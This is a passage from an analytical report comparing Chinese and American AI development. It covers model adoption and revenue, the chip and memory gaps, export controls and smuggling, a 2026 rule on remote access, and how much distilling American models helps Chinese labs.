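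Estimates of use within China vary widely, and they don't justify a confident claim that China leads. The same article reports that more than 600 million people in China, about 43% of the population, used generative AI by December 2025, up 142% in a year, though the figure comes from a government-controlled body. Microsoft put adoption in the second half of 2025 at 16.3% in China and 28.3% in the United States. Its data on China are weaker, but it used the same method for both countries. The Wire China likewise found that the top Chinese models had fewer regular users than the leading American ones, even though over 90% of Chinese people are online.

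### Who gets paid

Widespread use has not made Chinese developers much money. Krikorian (2026) writes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the revenue. If those figures are right, closed models earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of work. The figures come from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models and employs Krikorian, and they cover open models from every country. Still, the leading open models are mostly Chinese, so the revenue gap between Chinese and American developers is probably large.

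Investors seem to agree. DeepSeek was seeking funding at a valuation of $74 billion in August 2026, according to Nolan, while OpenAI and Anthropic were each hoping for a valuation of about $1 trillion when they go public. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Businessweek that Chinese labs have no clear path to profit and will lose money for years if they keep their present strategy.

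The causes of fast adoption in China also keep profits low. AI Proem's *Part II* describes price wars between developers and big technology platforms that bundle AI with other services or subsidise it. Chinese consumers are less willing than others to pay for software, according to Luong, and Beijing subsidises access to models that are already cheap.

Some companies have responded by becoming less open. Alibaba has kept its best Qwen models closed since September 2025 and now publishes only smaller ones (Jordamøn 2026, *The open-source runway*). The licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once they pass $20 million in revenue (Lambert 2026, *Open Language Models*). If this continues, China's lead in downloads may increasingly depend on models well behind its best.

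### The "two loops"

Luong argues that adoption will nevertheless compound into a lasting advantage, through two feedback loops.

The digital loop begins when a Chinese lab publishes a model's weights. Outside developers adapt the model and publish their versions, and rival labs can build on it without paying to pre-train their own. DeepSeek, for instance, used R1 to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models and claims that the result beats OpenAI's o1-mini. A popular release also helps a new company find staff, investors and customers.

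In the physical loop, companies use a model in factories, warehouses and robots, which generates data that isn't available on the internet. Engineers use this data to improve the model, which makes it worth using for harder jobs, and those jobs generate richer data. In one Guangdong factory, an AI system inspects products using high-definition cameras. It has cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saves the factory more than a million yuan ($140,000) a year.

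A factory inspection system doesn't need the general abilities of a frontier model, so an engineer can train a small open model on pictures from the production line and run it on modest hardware next to the machines. Nvidia researchers whom Luong cites estimate that small models cost a tenth to a thirtieth as much as frontier models for routine tasks. American export controls mainly restrict the chips used to train frontier models, so they do little to slow the spread of small ones. Luong concludes that the US may be protecting the wrong part of its AI lead.

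The argument depends on how much Chinese developers gain when others use their models. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't have to send the developer any data or, under many licences, any money. The developer can learn from the adaptations that people publish, but so can everyone else. Epoch AI points out that labs with a lot of computing power can copy from labs with less, especially from those that publish their models.

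The physical loop has a different weakness. Pictures of faulty parts should improve a system that detects them, but there is little reason to expect them to make a model better at programming or biology. Some Chinese scientists would disagree. Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues that language models must interact with the physical world to understand how it works. If he is right, robots and factories could offer another way to build frontier models, and China would be well placed to use it. So far this approach is a research programme and has not produced China's best models.

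### Plans and results

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks that many claims about China's advantages are wrong. In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, she disputes six that people use to argue that America must not slow down. Three concern the inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and the others concern commercial success, the use of open models and the spread of AI through the economy. She argues that people make these claims because they mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and a few examples for the general pattern.

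China's "AI Plus" policy is evidence of what officials want from AI, which is easy to mistake for what they have achieved. The State Council launched the policy in August 2025, with targets for bringing AI into science, industry, public services and governance. That October, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for more AI in industry, culture and public health. Soon afterwards, The Wire China judged that Chinese models still had a long way to go to meet the government's goals. Local officials who have to meet the targets may also be tempted to report success.

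Some evidence in Luong's paper supports Qian's other complaints. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half, but data centres there were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity. The Guangdong factory is also a single example, and its yearly savings are slightly more than $125,200, the top salary in a DeepSeek job advertisement that Businessweek found.

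Qian's objection has less force against the figures for downloads and tokens, which record what people did, and it doesn't show that the industrial plans will fail. According to an interview published by Harvard Kennedy School, spreading AI through the physical economy requires local governments that follow central guidance, state investors, manufacturers willing to try humanoid robots, and a large home market. China arguably has all of these, and a lead in language models doesn't provide any of them. But Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* warns that local governments are short of cash and may waste money competing with one another, and that the technology may hit unexpected limits.

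### What adoption can and cannot bring

A country can get richer from AI without having the best models. A factory that uses AI to cut inspection costs benefits even if a better model exists abroad, and thousands of such gains could make Chinese industry more competitive. This is most likely in robotics, because engineers learn a lot from watching machines fail in real workplaces.

Foreign adoption of Chinese models can also give China influence abroad. Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0, which received government funding, builds on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model builds on Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Chinese developers can then shape technical standards and pass on their models' censorship and security flaws. But their hold over these users is fairly weak, because nobody can take back weights that a foreign company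 has already downloaded. Beijing could only threaten to withhold later versions, and the company could switch to another open model.

But wider adoption does not by itself give a country first access to a new capability. If only the latest American model can find a certain kind of software flaw, having a weaker model in every Chinese factory doesn't help China find it. Adoption could help indirectly if it paid for more computing power. At present, though, American companies mostly have more money to spend on it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. China could therefore benefit greatly from AI, perhaps more than the United States in manufacturing, and still reach each dangerous capability several months later.

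## How large is the West's advantage in chips and other inputs?

China's best AI chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, a much longer lag than in AI models. In 2026 Nvidia will ship about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The gap in the computing power each side can use is smaller, because Chinese companies buy, smuggle and rent a lot of American hardware. China has plenty of researchers and more electricity than the United States, but neither can replace the missing chips.

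### Why advanced AI chips are hard for China to make

An AI chip combines logic dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The logic dies, pieces of silicon two or three centimetres across, do the arithmetic, and the memory beside them supplies data fast enough to keep them running. Huawei can design such a chip, but its Chinese suppliers struggle to make either component in quantity.

Manufacturers make logic dies with lithography machines, which project a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer. Later steps turn the pattern into transistors and wires. Light with a shorter wavelength can draw finer patterns. Only ASML builds the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, as 80,000 Hours recounts. SMIC, which makes dies for Huawei, has to use older machines and expose the finest layers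 several times, which is slower, costs more and leaves more room for error. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density that TSMC achieves for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

Large dies are also more likely to contain a defect. Suppose a factory makes phone chips of 137 square millimetres, and 70% of them have no defects. An 800-square-millimetre AI die covers the area of 5.8 phone chips, all of which must be free of defects, so the success rate falls to 0.7^5.8, or about 12%. That is probably why Huawei shrank the two dies in its Ascend 950 chip to about 400 square millimetres each, from about 665 in the previous model.

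Memory is currently the tighter limit. Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies and connecting them through a very wide, dense interface. Nvidia buys it from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The United States has banned sales of HBM to China since December 2024. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, made very little HBM before this year, and Chinese HBM is about two generations behind.

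Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's more recent B300 is rated nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT, and the gap is probably larger in practice because Nvidia's software is better. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

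Huawei makes up for some of this by wiring more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Epoch considers this the area where Huawei is most competitive. But bigger systems use more power and break down more often, and chips sit idle waiting for data unless the software puts related work on nearby chips.

### An advantage that several countries share

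American chips depend on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Korean memory, so the United States could not sustain the lead alone. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, attributes Huawei's production problems to American and allied controls on chip-making machines.

Huawei has done best where one of these countries or companies left a gap. In 2024 it obtained about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, in breach of the export controls. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months before the ban took effect. These purchases kept Huawei supplied through 2025. When investigators took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip that year, they found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

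Export controls on chipmaking tools still have gaps. According to Epoch's review of the tools Huawei needs for stacking dies, the controls cover Lam Research, an American company that makes machines for etching deep channels through silicon, but not its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. The machines that bond dies together are mostly uncontrolled. At Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

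The West's dependence on Taiwan for chips is a weakness, but a crisis there would not obviously favour China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruption of the chip supply.

### Where the usual figures come from

According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and makes about 50 times as much each year, while Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. All three figures need some qualification.

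Researchers usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of an H100. The measure leaves out memory and software, so it probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the US has 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the think tank's study. The figure can't describe total stocks of chips, which also include those that answer users' questions, recommend videos or sit idle. By the study's count, China has the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including smuggled and rented ones. Sixteen times that would be 74 million. But the whole world had only about 20 million in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Nvidia's entire output for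 the year adds only 23 million.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) is a better source on ownership. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power and five American companies owned over 70%, a ratio of about 14 to one. The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch has also used customs and production records to estimate where chips end up. By that measure, the United States has received 72% of AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, or seven to one. The American share rose from 60–63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter's summary of these data.

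Nobody knows precisely how much AI computing power China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal purchases, smuggling, domestic production and remote access, and arrived at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100 chips. A separate estimate by a colleague of its author, based on how much computing Chinese AI services and training runs require, came to almost the same number. The agreement offers limited reassurance because the second estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any given moment. The plausible range is 10% to 30%, and the total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

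The figure of 50 times refers to annual production. It is consistent with another Institute for Progress estimate, presented by Feith (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. Those numbers give a ratio of between 43 and 111, so 50 is near the low end, which assumes higher production by Huawei. Miller (2025) told another Senate committee that China's capacity to make the most advanced chips would be less than 5% of the West's in 2026 and 2027, which implies a ratio of more than 20.

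Epoch AI's estimate of the ratio is also lower than 50, at about 25. It expects 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia in 2026 and 880,000 from Huawei. The Huawei figure includes chips with foreign memory and chips with slower kinds of memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, the ratio would be nearly 200. Most of the disagreement about Chinese production is about which of these chips to count.

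The 16% figure can be worked out from Epoch's estimate of the 1.5 million AI chips that Huawei will make this year:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes into 240,000 of these chips, or 16%. But if the slower memory is Chinese too, as Epoch thinks likely, about two-thirds of Huawei's chips contain Chinese-made memory. The claim is correct only for HBM. The slower memory is a handicap, since the 950PR moves data at half the speed of the older 910C. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for the part of a model's work that depends least on memory.

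National totals are also a poor guide to what any one developer can spend on compute. Epoch found that frontier developers don't use most of the world's AI computing power. Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, more than the Institute for Progress's total for all of China, but it rents many of them to other companies. Anthropic's tenfold advantage over MiniMax and Z.ai in spending on compute is a more useful comparison for frontier development, as is the size of the largest sites. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

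### How China gets American chips

The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to supply about 65% of China's computing power in 2027. Chinese companies get these chips in several ways, both legal and illegal.

Licensed sales are the simplest way for China to get American chips, but Beijing has discouraged them. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with American limits. By the time Washington restricted it in April 2025, China had imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports itself.

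Much the same happened with the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale to China. The Trump administration announced the approval in December 2025. Under rules issued in January, exporters must show that American customers will not face shortages, and the chips must be available for independent testing in the United States. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying the chips, to protect its own chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) described H200 shipments as stalled, and Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for specialised AI chips was zero. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according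 to Tom's Hardware (2026). Beijing seems willing to accept a worse chip shortage now to build up Huawei.

80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies have turned to graphics cards normally used for games and design, buying more than a million Nvidia cards this year for AI work. These cards fall just under the export limits. Without knowing the models, we can't tell how much computing power they represent.

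Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power at the time. The estimate combines two methods. The first counts chips leaving legitimate supply chains. It adds up cases from indictments and press investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling to reach about 530,000. The second counts chips arriving in China by multiplying the number of black-market sellers by the amount each seemed to handle, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate has a wide 90% range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because the authorities may have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of the trade.

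In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a company that sent much of it on to China. Trade statistics also suggest that hardware is being diverted to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

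Enforcement can reduce this trade. According to 80,000 Hours, Malaysia began requiring export permits after Washington threatened to restrict the country's own chip supply, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Some of the trade may have moved to other countries.

American rules barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but until recently those companies could legally rent the same chips in someone else's data centre. 80,000 Hours calls renting the biggest channel for Chinese access to these chips. Tencent arranged to rent from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance used a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented capacity was in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.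 They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

The Institute for Progress estimated China's rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. It published that forecast while urging the US government to restrict rentals, which the government has now done.

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Most accounts date it to 16 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

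Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers involved. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats the same figure from TechCrunch.

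At the usual eight chips per server, the 300 servers in Malaysia would have been about three times over the limit. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected data centres. Those chips would be useful for answering users' questions but much less useful for a large training run. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that data centres that share workloads count as one.

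The rule also covers chips already installed. Data centres that serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers must check who owns a data centre's customers, and if the data centre won't provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customers are, except for American companies that file monthly reports. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt from the data-centre control, which may help companies like ByteDance.

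The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that selling computing time was outside its export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill that would have expanded its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, which the law firm takes as evidence of a split within the government.

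Early reports suggest that the rule is having some effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in Asia had spare capacity. It adds that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because American companies are also making distillation harder. These reports are weak evidence of how large the effect will be. Companies postpone releases for many reasons, and because the 90 days have not run out, the spare capacity may come from data centres that dropped Chinese customers early to be safe.

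Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. Beijing can also put pressure on Western supply chains. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November.

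### Researchers, electricity, data and money

80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that a growing number stay there to work. Some prominent people have also returned from the United States, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu.

But there is little sign of a general exodus. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at US institutions six years later. She adds that Chinese researchers made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, and that leading Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones. The study does not cover younger researchers who never left China, so the pool of talent there could still be growing. The American advantage in talent also depends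 on continuing to admit people from China, so a change in immigration policy could threaten it.

China's clearest advantage is electricity. It generates about twice as much as the United States, and TIME quotes an analyst who considers energy the key AI input on which America is least competitive. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that the country generates less per person than the United States. She argues more convincingly that power is useless for AI without chips. But cheap electricity makes it easier to use Huawei's less efficient chips in large numbers, and it would become much more valuable if China could get more chips.

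China's state surveillance records and its access to a domestic internet that foreigners can't fully use seem to give it little data advantage for general-purpose models. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and large platforms such as WeChat keep their data from outsiders, including other Chinese companies, so Chinese and American developers pre-train mostly on the same Western internet. Data for post-training matters more than it used to. Qian cites an estimate that post-training rose from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026. China's industry for producing this specialised data is younger than America's, and Chinese labs still buy some of what they need.

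American companies have far more money than Chinese ones, but the ratio depends on what is counted. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or 23 to one, according to Stanford figures in The Next Web (2026), but this leaves out much of the Chinese state's spending. For 2026, Goldman Sachs projects capital spending of $764 billion by the five largest American cloud and internet companies and $102 billion by China's major ones, or about seven to one (Heffernan, *United States vs China*, 2026). Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* warns that such comparisons may also understate China's total, because state-backed telecoms companies and many smaller firms do part of the building.

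More state money would help Chinese labs only a limited amount while they cannot buy the chips they want. According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all said publicly that limited access to advanced chips is the main constraint on their ambitions.

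## How does China keep up with less computing power?

Researchers estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, according to 80,000 Hours, but the average gap since 2023 has been seven months. Chinese developers seem to make up most of the difference by copying methods that American companies have already proved and by distilling American models. Without distillation, they would probably need several times as much compute, though there is little evidence for any exact figure.

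In April 2026 Epoch AI examined three ways for a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute to compete: inventing better methods, copying those of others, and using the outputs of stronger models. All three make a developer more efficient, but they narrow the gap only if they help the developer with less compute more than its rivals. For example, a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold disadvantage unchanged.

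### Inventing better methods

Chinese developers are good at saving compute. Chan, who studies Chinese technology, gave a House committee the example of DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which Z.ai has since adopted. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes about 5 billion comparisons in a text of 100,000 tokens. If the model compared each token with only 2,000 relevant earlier ones, it would need 200 million comparisons, plus some lighter computation to choose those tokens. Moonshot has a different design that handles up to a million tokens with much less compute.

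A shortage of computing power may even encourage this kind of work. Epoch AI points out that a small developer can more easily try a risky idea, because a company whose training runs are many times larger loses many times more if the idea fails.

But new ideas need testing, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so richer companies can test more ideas. Some inventions also save more compute the larger the training run. Epoch notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models and reasoning models, and doubts that poorer companies will invent faster than richer ones. When poorer companies do invent something, everyone else can read about it. Inventing new methods therefore probably favours the leader slightly.

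### Replicating other people's methods

Methods leak from American companies when researchers gossip or change jobs, and outsiders can sometimes reconstruct them from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

Knowing that an approach works also helps developers catch up. Several built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. According to a source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

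Followers also pay less for data and training environments, the simulated tasks on which models learn by trial and error. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, American companies pay a premium to get these when they are new. Sellers often offer the same products to more buyers some months later, at a far lower price. ChinaTalk calls the whole set of advantages that followers have "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

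Epoch AI doubts that copying other developers' methods makes up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research.

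Epoch's other objection, that leaders copy followers too, seems weaker because the leader can copy only what the follower discovers first, and most of the big discoveries on Epoch's list are American. Copying probably helps China more than the United States, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### How distillation works

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by the leading American developers. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls the model that supplies the outputs the "teacher" and the model that trains on them the "student".

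The developer collects prompts, such as programming tasks, and sends them to the teacher. It records the answers and, when available, the reasoning behind them. It can then discard bad answers, for instance by running the code and keeping only what works. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, much as in pre-training. CNAS (2026) notes that the developer chooses what to ask and how often, so it can concentrate on the skills its own model lacks.

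Training a student model on worked solutions takes less compute than reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model may need dozens of attempts at a problem, and may learn little more from each one than whether the final answer was right. With a worked solution, the student can learn from every token.

In the original technique, the student model trained on the probability that the teacher model assigned to every possible answer, so it also learned which wrong answers were nearly right. The technique comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues, which Toner (2026) cites in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A customer of Claude or ChatGPT normally gets only the text, which is presumably why Epoch AI calls "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on it.

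Distillation works much better when the developer owns the teacher model. A developer that distils a rival's model through a public service can usually train the student only on the teacher's ready-made answers. For its Qwen3 models, Alibaba had its own teacher guide the student through the student's attempts, which took about a tenth as much compute as reinforcement learning. The student scored 74.4% on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 55.0% when it learned only from ready-made answers.

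### What a smaller student loses

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI gives the scores in per cent:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
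| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

"Active" parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student model is about a twentieth of its size.

The smallest student model scores nearly as well as R1 on MATH, the easier mathematics test, but 51 points lower on the AIME and 38 points lower on the science test. Its science score is only nine points above the roughly 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options. The MATH results alone would therefore make distillation look almost perfect.

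The saving in compute also depends on the test. Epoch found that the students needed several times less compute than ordinary pre-training to reach a given score on the science test, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. The evidence from wider sets of tests is patchier. Olmo 3, an open model, beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of the reasons. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5 mini, only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5 mini does quite a bit worse on some benchmarks.

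Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Of the three routes, distillation most clearly favours the follower, because a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

### What American companies say happened

Toner told the senators that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes about 13 million of these to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot, which leaves very few for DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

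The numbers in Anthropic's September report were much larger. Five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged 151 million messages with Claude in three months, mostly about software engineering and long tasks.

Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from the exchanges cited in the February accusation.

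The US government then made the same accusation in an advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to extracts in PJ Media's *China’s $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026), the agencies claimed that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. They also said that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

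Message counts don't measure how much the student models improved. Interconnects calls the effect of the February campaigns very mixed, and considers most distillation fairly benign, with developers using a strong model to clean up data they already have. Anthropic, which made both counts, has a stake in the matter because it loses business to cheap imitations and wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but they could have picked that up from chatbot conversations that people post online.

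Several leading Chinese developers reject the claim that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US Commerce Department officials raised it at meetings in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in the same article, found that distilling American models had spread from universities into industry with Beijing's encouragement.

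The officials have a point, since distillation is legal in itself and Western developers do it too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines, an American company, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 when post-training its Inkling model. Moonshot publishes its weights and allows this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals from training on their models' outputs. War on the Rocks argues that the real offence is the fake identities and other deceptions that some Chinese companies allegedly used to get access.

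Not every Chinese developer relies on American models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after a tour of most of the leading labs, objects to blaming the whole country for what some companies do. In July ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly told them that distillation would at best keep closing the gap and would hardly help them overtake anyone. He also acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result of the ban, which is some evidence that distillation matters. Another report said the ban was meant to avoid angering the White House.

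### Does distillation close half the gap?

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has made the best-known estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese companies. According to ChinaTalk, the institute started with the 16-fold American advantage in compute and used the historical relationship between compute and capability to convert it into a 13-month lead. It then used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of that lead, or half. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

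A simple illustration shows how four times the chips can halve a 16-fold disadvantage. Assume that capability follows the logarithm of compute, so that every doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability. Sixteen is four doublings, and if they are worth 13 months together, each is worth 3.25 months. Multiplying the follower's chips by four is two doublings, or 6.5 months. If distillation is worth *d* times the chips, then:

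remaining lag = 13 months × log(16 / d) / log(16)

| Distillation is worth | Remaining lag | Share of the 13 months recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 months | 0% |
| 2 times the chips | 9.75 months | 25% |
| 4 times the chips | 6.5 months | 50% |
| 8 times the chips | 3.25 months | 75% |

How many months behind a computing disadvantage puts China depends on how fast the leader improves. A 16-fold disadvantage equals 13 months only if American chips and software together improve about 13-fold a year. At fivefold a year, it would equal almost 21 months, and at thirtyfold about ten. The true rate is very uncertain, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that better software alone cuts the compute needed for a given capability severalfold a year, and possibly tenfold or more.

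The half comes from the factor of four, not from that rate, and the evidence for the factor of four is weak. In the R1 experiments, the student models were far smaller than the teacher model, and DeepSeek owned the teacher and could see all its reasoning. A company training a model with trillions of parameters on Claude's answers is in a different position, and the saving could be smaller or larger.

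The estimate also fits the measured gap a little too neatly, because if distillation accounts for the entire difference between 13 months and six or seven, then cheaper datasets, leaked methods and China's own inventions contribute nothing. ChinaTalk thinks that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, and that the real gap is about two months longer because American companies hold back models. These claims can all be true only if the compute disadvantage alone would put China well over 13 months behind.

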